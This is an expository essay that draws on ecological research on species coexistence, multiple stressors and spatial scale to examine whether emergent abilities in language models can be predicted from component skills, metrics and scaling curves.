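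The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Friedman's team tested mixtures in which some species survived and others died out, whereas Chang's communities contained only species that had already survived. Chang's pairs could therefore reveal only one kind of mistake, predicting that a species will die out when it persists. They can't show how often the rule correctly predicts extinction.

Predictions from pairs can succeed even when a rule based on winners and losers fails. Suppose three species, A, B and C, each reach 100 alone. C harms A strongly ($\alpha$ = 1.5), B harms C moderately ($\alpha$ = 0.6), and the other effects are negligible. With only A and C present, C stays at 100 and A dies out. With all three, B stays at 100, C falls to 40, and A settles at 100 − 1.5 × 40 = 40. Someone who knew only that C beats A would expect A to die out, but the competition equations predict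 the result exactly. A survives because B suppresses C, which involves no higher-order interaction.

Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026), in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, found the same effect in simulations that started with 80 species and let them affect each other only in pairs. When competition was strong and varied enough, most stable communities included at least one pair that could not coexist alone. In a community of ten species, as many as 60% of the pairs could be of this kind, close to the highest proportions in laboratory studies. The simulations show that higher-order interactions are not needed to explain Chang's results, though the real bacteria may still have them. Testing for them would require measuring how strongly the species in each pair affect each other and using those measurements to predict the whole community.

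That prediction may be very hard in practice. In the example, the direct effect of C on A is −1.5 and the indirect effect of B through C is (−1.5) × (−0.6) = +0.9, so A ends up at 1 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 of its maximum. In a large community with strong competition, longer chains of effects can matter more than short ones. A species may then harm another directly but help it overall, and small errors in measuring the pairs can grow into large errors in the prediction. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi estimated what happens when each measurement is wrong by about 10%. In communities that amplify errors moderately, only about half of the sets of species predicted to coexist would do so. In communities that amplify errors four times as strongly, only 15% would.

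Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi call this coexistence emergent even though the pair effects fully determine it. It would not be emergent under Broad's definition, which assumes complete knowledge of the parts, but ecologists often cannot predict it from real measurements.

### Combining skills in language models

A researcher would apply this test to a language model by treating skills as the components and asking whether they predict what the model does when it must combine them. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) offer a mathematical theory of how skills combine. They assume that understanding any short text takes a certain number of skills, drawn at random from a very large set, and that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding.

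They also rely on loss falling predictably with scale. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. The rest roughly halves when the model and its training text both become ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times as much computation.

As a simplified example, suppose a model misunderstands 10% of texts and one ten times larger misunderstands 5%. If we join the texts in pairs, the larger model misunderstands part of at most 10% of the joined texts. It therefore does at least as well on joined texts as the smaller model did on single ones, even though each joined text uses twice as many skills. Arora and Goyal extend this argument to show that the competence they can guarantee for the smaller model on single skills also holds for the larger model on pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase in size extends the guarantee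 to groups of four.

There are so many possible groups of skills that the training text can contain only a small fraction of them. A model that can handle even a tenth of the groups must have learned to combine skills in ways it had never seen.

The theory predicts a general, gradual tendency. Because it doesn't require a list of skills, it applies widely but can't predict when a particular ability will appear. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that it also can't predict how fast a model will improve in a specialised area such as mathematics or coding. Their measure of competence in a skill counts success on texts that also require several other skills, so it doesn't measure that skill separately.

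### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each prompt named a random topic and a random set of skills, and asked the model to use all of them in a few sentences. Either GPT-4 or LLaMA-2 70B marked the answers, including its own. When the researchers took the test themselves, they needed more than seven minutes on average to combine four skills.

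The models in the table are now several generations old. Each score is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 gave the model full marks in at least one of three attempts.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | not tested | not tested |

The main results start at two skills, so they can't show how well single skills predict a combination, but they allow a rough prediction from pairs. Six skills make three pairs, and if GPT-4 had handled each pair independently, it would have earned full marks on 0.94³ = 83% of the six-skill prompts. Allowing for the three attempts lowers this to about 54%, still far above the actual 29%. On this calculation, combining many skills was harder for GPT-4 than its performance on pairs would predict.

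Yu and colleagues instead concluded from the scores that GPT-4 could combine skills in ways absent from its training text. They estimated that a large collection of web text would contain at most 7% of the possible combinations of five skills and a topic. After they removed common skills and marked more strictly, GPT-4 still succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been new combinations. For six skills, the figures were 0.1% and 8%. This is good evidence if the skills occur independently in ordinary text, but Yu and colleagues checked that assumption only for pairs.

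Marking is another source of error. LLaMA-2 70B scored 90% on two skills when it marked its own answers, but 28% when GPT-4 marked them. The researchers checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 more reliable. A forecaster who compared scores from different markers could easily mistake a change of marker for a change in ability.

### A jump that the components predict

Okawa and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained image-generating models on simple artificial images and tracked their progress on combinations of concepts missing from the training images. For example, a model might have to draw a blue triangle after seeing only red triangles and blue circles. The ability to produce new combinations appeared suddenly, and the researchers' explanation was that progress on the separate capabilities multiplies.

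If a task needs $n$ skills and the model applies skill $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

This is the same kind of rule as the predator baseline, and it also describes long answers in which every step must be right. For example, a task might need three skills, two of which already work 95% of the time. The model succeeds on 9% of attempts when the third skill works 10% of the time, and on 81% when it works 90% of the time. Someone who tracked only the finished task would see little progress until the third skill improved, while tracking all three skills would show which one was holding the model back.

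A capability can therefore appear suddenly without being emergent in the sense used here. If the product of the separate skills predicts the jump, those skills fully explain it. Okawa and colleagues hypothesized that this may partly account for sudden abilities in large modern models. Their evidence comes from artificial images, where the researchers choose the concepts and know exactly which combinations the model has seen.

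None of these three AI studies measured the parts first and then predicted the whole from them, as Vandermeer did. Arora and Goyal predicted a broad trend without measuring any skill. Yu and colleagues measured combinations of skills but did not score each skill separately. Okawa and colleagues used the separate capabilities to explain a jump after observing it.

### What a forecast from skills would require

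Testers who want to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of software could divide the task into finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and getting the code past the software's defences. They would test the second step separately by giving the model a flaw that a person had found, and the third by giving it working code that a person had written. If the model succeeds at the three steps 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, multiplying those rates gives a predicted success rate of 12% for the whole task.

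The testers must choose the rule before they see the result. If they assumed that the weakest skill alone sets the limit, they would predict 40% from the same measurements. If they chose the rule afterwards, they could claim to have predicted either outcome.

Researchers must also fix the list of skills in advance. Otherwise, after a failed prediction, they could add "planning" to the list and give it whatever score makes the prediction match the result, much as Clements added categories for vegetation that did not match his theory.

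If the model completed the whole task 30% of the time, Billick and Case's three explanations would all be possible. The rule might be wrong because the flaws that are easiest to find are also the easiest to exploit. The testers might have overlooked a skill, such as noticing a failed attempt and trying again. Or the model might write better code for a flaw it found itself because it has already studied the program. Only this last explanation resembles a higher-order interaction, and testers could check it by comparing the code the model writes for flaws it found with the code it writes for the same flaws when a person supplies them.

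Skills are harder to separate than species. Vandermeer could put *Blepharisma* in its own tube, but a test of whether a model can exploit a flaw also tests whether it can read code and follow instructions. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three skills form three pairs, while the 101 skills in Skill-Mix form 5,050 pairs and 166,650 trios. A forecaster could measure only a few of these, and would have to choose the ones that matter before knowing how the model performs the task.

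## How the choice of metric creates or removes a jump

A stressor is an environmental condition, such as temperature or the amount of a pollutant, that human activity has pushed outside its usual range. Most ecosystems now face several at once, and ecologists try to predict their joint effect from experiments on each one alone. They call the joint effect synergism if it is worse than predicted and antagonism if it is milder. The same result can count as either, depending on how the ecologist combines the separate effects. Since 2023, AI researchers have similarly disputed whether sudden jumps in ability come from the models or from the metrics used to measure them.

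### One result, two opposite interactions

Suppose all the snails survive in clean, cool water, 50% survive in warm water and 60% survive in cool water with a pesticide. An ecologist who adds the losses of 50 and 40 percentage points expects 10% to survive both stressors together. A second ecologist multiplies the survival rates and expects 30%. If 20% survive, the first reports antagonism and the second reports synergism from the same data.

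Folt and colleagues (1999), in *Synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, compared both rules, and a third, with laboratory results on heat, a toxin and shortage of food. Under the third rule, now usually called dominance, only the worse stressor matters. If $C$ is survival without stressors and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are survival with each one, the predictions are

$$\text{additive: } S_A + S_B - C, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } \frac{S_A \times S_B}{C}, \qquad \text{dominance: } \min(S_A, S_B)$$

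Ecologists use the same multiplicative rule for two predators. Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, explain that each rule makes a different assumption about which animals are sensitive. If warm water alone would kill 50 of 100 snails and a pesticide alone would kill 40, the total killed by both depends on how many snails are sensitive to both.

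| Rule | Which snails are sensitive | Sensitive to both | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Different snails for each stressor | 0 | 10 |
| Multiplicative | Sensitivities unrelated | 20 | 30 |
| Dominance | The same snails as far as possible | 40 | 50 |

A survival rate of 20% would mean that 10 snails were sensitive to both stressors. That could happen even if the warm water didn't change how the pesticide affects any snail. Only a survival rate below 10% or above 50% would rule out this explanation.

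Billick and Case's warning about logarithms applies here, because taking logarithms of the data changes the usual statistical test from the additive rule to the multiplicative one. Pimentel and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of the studies in a well-known review of marine stressors took logarithms but discussed their results as if the baseline were additive.

Switching from survival to mortality can also change the prediction. Suppose that 90% of snails survive without stressors, 45% with one and 54% with the other. The multiplicative rule predicts that 45 × 54 ÷ 90, or 27%, will survive both. The same formula applied to death rates gives 55 × 46 ÷ 10, or 253% dead. The additive rule gives the same answer for survival and mortality, but it can predict negative survival. *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* replaces negative predictions with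 zero.

### Choosing the baseline from the mechanism

In *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems*, Crain, Kroeker and Halpern (2008) classified 38% of joint effects as antagonistic, 36% as synergistic and 26% as additive. In *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015) reclassified the same data as 43% antagonistic, 31% synergistic and 26% additive. They kept the additive baseline and mainly changed how they labelled cases in which the two stressors push in opposite directions.

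One of their examples is leaves decaying in a stream. Nutrients speed up the decay and sediment slows it, but suppose the leaves decay fastest when both are present. In the 2008 scheme, opposing stressors were synergistic only if the joint result was more negative than the sum of their effects. An ecologist who recorded the mass of leaves remaining would find less than expected and report synergism, while one who recorded the rate of loss would find more than expected and report antagonism. Piggott and colleagues proposed judging the joint effect by its size, whichever direction it went, which makes this case synergistic under both measures.

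Ecologists must still choose a baseline. Schäfer and Piggott (2018), in *Advancing understanding and prediction in multiple stressor research through a mechanistic basis*, advised them to base the choice on what they know about the mechanism: how each stressor acts, which organisms are sensitive to it and how its effect grows with its intensity. Suppose a poison kills 5% of snails at one dose and 50% at double the dose. If an ecologist treated two single doses as separate stressors, the additive rule would predict 10% deaths, and the actual 50% would look like strong synergism even though only one chemical was present. For chemicals that act in the same way, toxicologists therefore add the doses, adjusted for strength, before they calculate the deaths.

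In *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, Dey and Koops (2021) doubted that mechanisms were yet understood well enough to make predictions. They compared five baselines with the results of 121 experiments. Only 29% of the joint effects were within five percentage points of the additive prediction, but 54% were within the range of the five baselines. All five baselines assume that the stressors act independently, so more than half of the results could be explained without an interaction. Some of those stressors may still have interacted, because an interaction can produce a result inside the range.

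The errors of all five baselines had standard deviations of 31 to 36 percentage points, so an ecologist who relied on any one of them would often have been badly wrong. Dey and Koops recommend giving managers the range from several reasonable baselines. That range reflects the uncertainty, but it can be very wide. In one of their examples, two stressors kill 30% and 11% of a population separately, and the baselines predict that together they would kill anywhere from 30% to 78%.

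The highest figure comes from a baseline in which each animal can withstand a certain total amount of stress and dies when the total exceeds it. Neither stressor changes how the other works, yet together they kill far more animals than the total each would kill alone. Stress rises gradually, but each animal is either alive or dead. Many AI benchmarks also turn a gradual quantity into an all-or-nothing score.

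### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of scoring had produced many of the jumps reported in language models. They proposed that the models had improved smoothly and that the researchers' metrics had made the improvement look sudden. By an emergent ability they meant a sharp and unpredictable change in performance on a task as models grow, regardless of whether the parts explain the whole.

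Their derivation starts from the smooth fall in loss. As an illustration, suppose that the loss per token, $\ell$, follows a power law in the number of parameters, $N$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

By the definition of loss, the probability of the right token is then $p = e^{-\ell}$, which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the test gives a point only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected score is

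$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

A metric that counts mistakes gives a very different picture. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. If the answer has the right length, its expected value is about $L(1-p)$. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that a token is right ($p$) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match ($p^{10}$) |
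|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model makes two fewer mistakes per answer in the second row than in the first, and two fewer again in the third. Exact match rises by less than three percentage points in the first step and by 32 points in the second. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired the ability.

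Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a true score of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a test of 100 questions, so a researcher would probably record the ability as absent. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same model would get about ten right. If the researcher has also tested few large models, the results may include no scores between near zero and high.

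Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. For a single question, multiplying the token probabilities is exact if each probability assumes that the earlier tokens were right. The result can be far off when a researcher uses one average $p$ for every token of every question. Suppose that a model has $p$ = 0.99 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest. The average is 0.645, and 0.645¹⁰ is about 1%, but the model would get about 45% of the questions right. As with prey of different sizes, the result depends on variation that the average leaves out. In a model like this, exact match would rise mainly because questions moved from the hard half to the easy half, and the number of mistakes would fall in proportion.

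### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ predicts.

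This is good evidence that the choice of metric contributed to the jump. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth, because OpenAI offered only four model sizes at the time, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Partial credit is also not the same as partial ability to add, since a model can get the last digit of a sum right without being able to carry.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looked for jumps in BIG-bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks that researchers score with 39 main metrics. It used an existing formula that divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model to the next. If five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80, the result is 80 ÷ 1 = 80, but if they score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, it is only 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Possible jumps appeared under at most five of the metrics. In a separate list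 that a researcher had compiled by hand, more than 92% of emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

These figures should be compared with the share of all tasks that used those two metrics. If nearly all tasks did, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics had no influence. The formula also ignores the sizes of the models, so a steady improvement can get a high value if four small models are close in size and the fifth is a hundred times larger. Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that some combinations of task, metric and model family will show a jump by chance if researchers examine enough of them. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although the figures they give multiply to 88,000.

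Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models whose BIG-bench outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% goes from no points to full marks on the multiple-choice grade, while its Brier score hardly changes. For a whole benchmark to jump this way, though, many answers would have to change from wrong to right at about the same model size.

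Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but their performance seemed to jump when they had to get several right in a row.

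The image experiments prove that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump. They do not show that this happened in any particular language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that some sudden abilities may be real. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments had not tested this, because they compared ways of scoring whole models and did not measure any model's components.

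### A threshold that remains under smooth metrics

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues published the most detailed experimental reply that year, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and saved copies at regular intervals. They tested the copies on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against the model's loss instead of its size.

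Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

To find out whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The probability of the right answer also stayed at the guessing level until about the same loss. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but this was not a sign of knowledge. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% has a Brier score of

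$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

where lower is better. Suppose that another model also knows nothing, but gives 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the others. Its score averages 1.02. If it merely stops being overconfident, its score will improve smoothly to 0.75 while it still knows none of the answers. Before the threshold, the models never did better than 0.75.

The smooth curves for LaMDA could partly reflect the same kind of change, so a continuous metric alone is not enough to show gradual progress. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly concludes from Du's results that researchers must interpret a metric against baselines suited to the task. For a multiple-choice exam, the obvious baseline is a model that has learned only the format.

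A threshold in loss also helps to explain why the model size at which an ability appears varies, because a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. Du and colleagues point out that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model could outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one of the exams, which they attribute to more training text and better filtering.

The evidence from Du and colleagues supports a delayed start more than a sudden jump, since scores rose gradually once loss fell below 2.2. They also did not try continuous metrics on the word problems, where scoring by exact match could have made improvement appear to start later than it did. Other developers cannot use 2.2 as a warning level, because loss depends on the training text and how the model divides it into tokens. Someone who had only the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues also trained would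 have seen scores close to guessing on all four benchmarks.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked small models through training, using continuous measures of the text they produced, including word length and vocabulary. Several measures changed abruptly at the same time, which the paper interprets as a real reorganisation of the model. An all-or-nothing metric cannot explain these changes, because the study used none. But the measures all describe the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. An abrupt change in the words a small model produces also does not necessarily give it a useful new ability.

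### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through each step of the scoring. They used models from five families, with up to 13 billion parameters.

Scoring starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could have written. The next step divides this by the total probability of all the options listed in the question:

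$$p_{\text{share}} = \frac{p(\text{right option})}{\sum_i p(\text{option } i)}$$

A model gets a multiple-choice question right if the correct option's share of the total probability it gives to the options is larger than any other option's. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely the result of each scoring step followed training computation. On a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the start, but for only about 40% after the probabilities were divided by their total to get shares. Turning the shares into right or wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

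The difficulty comes from the wrong options, whose probabilities also affect whether a model gets a question right. Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the right one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right option has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from 67% to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. In the data, the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together, but for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not necessarily cancel these changes, because the result on each question depends on whether a particular wrong option overtakes the right one.

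Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the relationship with computation. This weakens the 2023 paper's claim that continuous metrics make changes both smooth and predictable, because a score can change by small amounts and still be hard to forecast.

The raw probability of the right answer is easier to forecast, but it can rise without the model knowing any more about the subject. For example, a model might learn that exam answers are usually A, B, C or D, which makes the right letter more probable. This may help reconcile the two 2024 studies, because the probability of the right option can rise steadily from the beginning even while it is no more probable than the wrong ones.

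Smooth metrics have still proved useful for some predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, an experiment with 25 collections of training text and 14 sizes of small model. With metrics based on probabilities, researchers could predict which of two collections would produce the better model on several benchmarks. They were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used 0.01% of the target model's computation. Such predictions help a developer choose training data, but they are easier than forecasting when a model will first be able to do something.

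### What a smooth curve proves

A jump in a score is foreseeable in principle if researchers can find a quantity that improves steadily and know how it determines the score. The useful ability may still have arrived suddenly. In the ten-token example, the smallest model gives a completely correct answer once in a thousand attempts, and the largest does so nine times out of ten. If only a completely correct answer is useful, the ability went from almost absent to reliable, even if $p$ rose smoothly.

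Schäfer and Piggott's advice to start from the mechanism also helps here. Whether partial credit makes sense depends on what someone will do with the answer. A translation with one wrong word in ten may still be worth reading, but a password with one wrong character will not work, whichever metric is used. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that changing the metric could remove a jump from a graph, but they accepted that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that human judgement may itself have thresholds.

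Exact match on a single attempt can also be the wrong measure of danger, because an attacker may be able to try many times and recognise success. If attempts are independent, a model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, while a model with a 0.1% chance has about a 9% chance. For this attacker, most of the jump comes between $p$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.7, where exact match on one attempt hardly changes. Allowing retries moves the jump to a smaller model without removing it, so a tester who allowed only one attempt would see it too late.

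A jump can also be much harder to forecast in practice than in principle. Forecasters need the loss on this particular kind of answer, because the average over all text can hide it. They must then extrapolate that loss to a model that does not exist yet. Because the predicted score is $e^{-L\ell}$, underestimating the loss by $\delta$ multiplies the prediction by $e^{L\delta}$. With ten tokens and an underestimate of 0.02, the forecast is about 22% too high, so a true score of 35% becomes a prediction of 43%. With 200 tokens that must all be right, the same underestimate makes the forecast about 55 times the true score.

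## How the level of description decides what looks sudden

Even with a fixed metric, how sudden an ability looks depends on whether each point on the graph stands for one test question, one trained model or the average of many models. Ecologists make a similar choice when they decide whether to count birds in a clearing, a forest or a continent, and the choice can reverse their conclusions.

### Grain and extent

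Wiens (1989), in *Spatial Scaling in Ecology*, describes the scale of a field study by its grain and its extent. The grain is the size of the smallest unit observed, such as the one-metre square in which a botanist counts plants, and the extent is the whole area studied. Wiens compares them to a sieve's mesh size and overall size. A botanist can't detect patterns finer than the grain, and can generalise beyond the extent only by assuming that nature works the same way at every scale, which Wiens considers false.

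In *The problem of pattern and scale in ecology*, Levin (1992) called this the central problem of the field and argued that no single scale is the natural one for studying ecosystems, because they vary on many scales of space, time and organisation. Ecologists had often chosen a scale out of habit. Wiens cites a survey of nearly 100 field experiments, half of which used plots no more than a metre across, although the organisms differed greatly in size.

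Grain affects how variable a landscape looks. Suppose that the number of plants varies from plot to plot with variance $\sigma^2$, and that neighbouring plots have nothing in common. If a botanist merges the plots into blocks of $k$ and takes the average of each block, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{block average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

With blocks of 100 plots, the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its former value. In a patchy landscape, it falls more slowly because neighbouring plots resemble each other. Either way, the landscape looks smoother in large blocks than in small plots, and both descriptions are accurate.

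Wiens suggested there may be "domains of scale", ranges of scale within which a relationship holds steady. Ecologists could extend a result to other scales in the same domain, but beyond its edge a correlation might vanish or change sign. For example, differences in how fast dead leaves decay depend locally on the leaves and the organisms that eat them, but regionally on climate. Wiens added that some relationships may change continuously with scale, and warned ecologists not to assume that domains exist.

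### Two birds that avoid each other and occur together

One of Wiens's examples is a pair of small insect-eating birds, the least flycatcher and the American redstart. According to Wiens, flycatchers keep redstarts away within four-hectare plots, but the two species tend to occur together across the region. The original study, *Habitat Selection by Breeding American Redstarts in Response to a Dominant Competitor* (Sherry and Holmes, 1988), supports a narrower claim.

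At one site that Sherry and Holmes studied in a New Hampshire forest, flycatchers occupied the northern part from 1975 to 1980, and male redstarts aged two or more usually settled elsewhere. After the flycatchers disappeared, the older redstarts came to prefer the northern part. The vegetation had changed too, but gradually and over the whole site, so that change can't explain such an abrupt move.

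The researchers also removed the flycatchers from two other sites. At one, the number of territories held by older redstarts rose from 2.5 to 5.5 within a year. Flycatchers returned in 1985, and by 1987 the number had fallen to 1.5.

Only the older male redstarts avoided flycatchers. Yearlings settled where older males were absent, often among the flycatchers. On the four-hectare sites, each additional flycatcher territory was associated with 0.19 fewer territories of older redstarts, but only 0.08 fewer redstart territories in total. The sites were too few to test these figures statistically. Across 46 states and provinces, the abundances of the two species were positively correlated (0.56).

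Sherry and Holmes found no scale at which the total numbers of the two species were clearly inversely related. The reversal that Wiens describes therefore depends on a change in both the scale and what the researchers counted. The local result is about where older males settle, and the regional result is about how many redstarts of any age there are.

The two results are compatible because both species prefer deciduous forest of similar age, which brings them to the same regions, and within a forest the flycatchers chase the redstarts. An invented example shows how this can reverse a correlation even when an ecologist counts the same thing at both scales:

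| Plot | Flycatchers | Redstarts |
|---|---|---|
| Good forest, first plot | 10 | 6 |
| Good forest, second plot | 6 | 8 |
| Poor forest, first plot | 2 | 1 |
| Poor forest, second plot | 0 | 2 |

Within each forest, the plot with more flycatchers has fewer redstarts. Across all four plots, the two species increase together, because the good forest has more of both. The covariance over all the plots is the sum of two parts:

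$$\operatorname{cov}_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{cov}_{\text{within forests}}}_{-1.25} + \underbrace{\operatorname{cov}_{\text{between forest averages}}}_{9.63} = 8.38$$

An ecologist who studied only one forest would see the first part and conclude that the birds avoid each other, while one who had only each forest's average would see the second part.

### Levels above and below

Hierarchy theory, which Allen and Starr (1982) presented and O'Neill and colleagues (1986) developed, explains such cases in general terms. It describes nature as a set of levels that differ in size and speed. Small, fast processes take place inside large, slow ones, which limit what the fast ones can do. The make-up of the forest, for example, changes over decades and limits where redstarts can live. Within those limits, flycatchers may attack them many times a day where the two species' territories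 overlap.

The philosopher James Feibleman had given a similar rule in 1954. He held that the mechanism of anything lies at the level below it and its purpose at the level above, so one should study all three levels together. Ecologists who follow the rule usually replace "purpose" with constraints or surroundings. To explain where older redstarts settle, they would look at attacks by flycatchers on the level below and the distribution of deciduous forest on the level above. If they studied only one, they would predict the wrong pattern at the other scale.

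The rule doesn't include a method for choosing the levels. Wiens points out that ecologists tend to pick levels that seem natural to people, which may not suit a barnacle or a reef fish.

Even the ecosystem may be a poor choice of unit. O'Neill (2001), in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, argued that ecologists did not discover the ecosystem but adopted it in advance as a way of looking at nature. A boundary that suits the water in a lake may not suit the animals. Calculations for a small area can even give a population of half a top predator. A forest plot also recovers from damage partly through organisms arriving from outside, so a plot within a large forest behaves differently from the same plot in isolation.

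Whether an ecosystem has changed drastically can depend on how ecologists define it. Suppose extra nutrients turn a clear lake green and many of its species disappear. Ecologists who define the ecosystem as its list of species would say it has died and another has replaced it, while those who define it as a set of functions, such as recycling nutrients, would say the same ecosystem has survived in an altered form.

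O'Neill found that both definitions lead to odd results. Arctic tundra is more stable than tropical forest when judged by its species list, because a short list is more likely to recover in full. The boundary between grassland and scrub may disappear when ecosystems are judged by function, because similar processes occur on both sides. O'Neill answered the question in the title with "Probably not", but he wanted ecologists to consider an ecosystem's size, its surroundings and the period of observation before judging its stability.

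### Scope instead of level

Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, argued that explaining emergence by levels is circular, because people define a level by the emergent properties that appear there and then use the level to explain those properties. Ryan proposed describing systems by scope and resolution instead. Scope is the set of components and the period of time that a description covers. Resolution is the finest difference the description can capture, which is close to what Wiens calls grain.

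Ryan argues that changing the resolution can't create a new property. Anyone who knows how to convert a detailed description into a coarse one of the same components can find the property that way, so the detailed description already contained it. If the property seemed new, the observer had overlooked it. Ryan calls this weak emergence. A novel emergent property requires a wider scope, because it belongs to a set of components but to no smaller part of that set.

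One of Ryan's examples is a method of splitting a secret so that no single piece reveals anything. In a simple version, someone takes a secret number $D$ from 0 to 10 and a random number $a$ from the same range, and calculates two pieces:

$$q(1) = D + a, \qquad q(2) = D + 2a$$

subtracting 11 as often as necessary to bring each result below 11. If the secret is 7 and $a$ is 3, the pieces are 10 and 2. A person who holds only the 10 has learned nothing, because every possible secret fits some value of $a$. With both pieces, anyone can calculate that $a$ = 2 − 10 = −8, which becomes 3 after adding 11, and that the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.

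The secret is an emergent property of the pair by Ryan's definition, but not by Salt's, because someone who had observed both pieces separately could work out the secret. Ryan's definition therefore can't be used to tell whether a property was predictable, but it is more useful for deciding what to include in a test.

Ryan points out that people often credit one component with a property of a larger system. They say that a key can open a door, although this ability belongs to the key and the lock together. An AI model's ability to carry out a cyberattack may likewise belong to the model together with its tools, instructions and token budget. The models in AISI's simulated attack, for instance, succeeded only with a large enough budget. If developers give an existing model a new tool, the combination may suddenly be able to do something neither could do alone, and a scaling curve for the model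 would not show the change.

Ryan concedes that the choice of components can lead an observer to attribute a property to the wrong scope. Ryan also argues that nobody can predict a completely new emergent property with certainty, because more than one nonlinear theory will fit past observations. This is true, but certainty is too high a standard. Vandermeer's nonlinear competition equations correctly predicted which protozoa would survive in a mixture he had not used to fit them.

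### Gaps between model sizes

On a scaling curve, the grain is the spacing between model sizes and the extent is the range from the smallest model to the largest. Two GPT-3 models, one 13 times the size of the other, scored 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. Those scores could reflect a sudden jump, but they would also fit a steady gain of 19 percentage points with each doubling in size.

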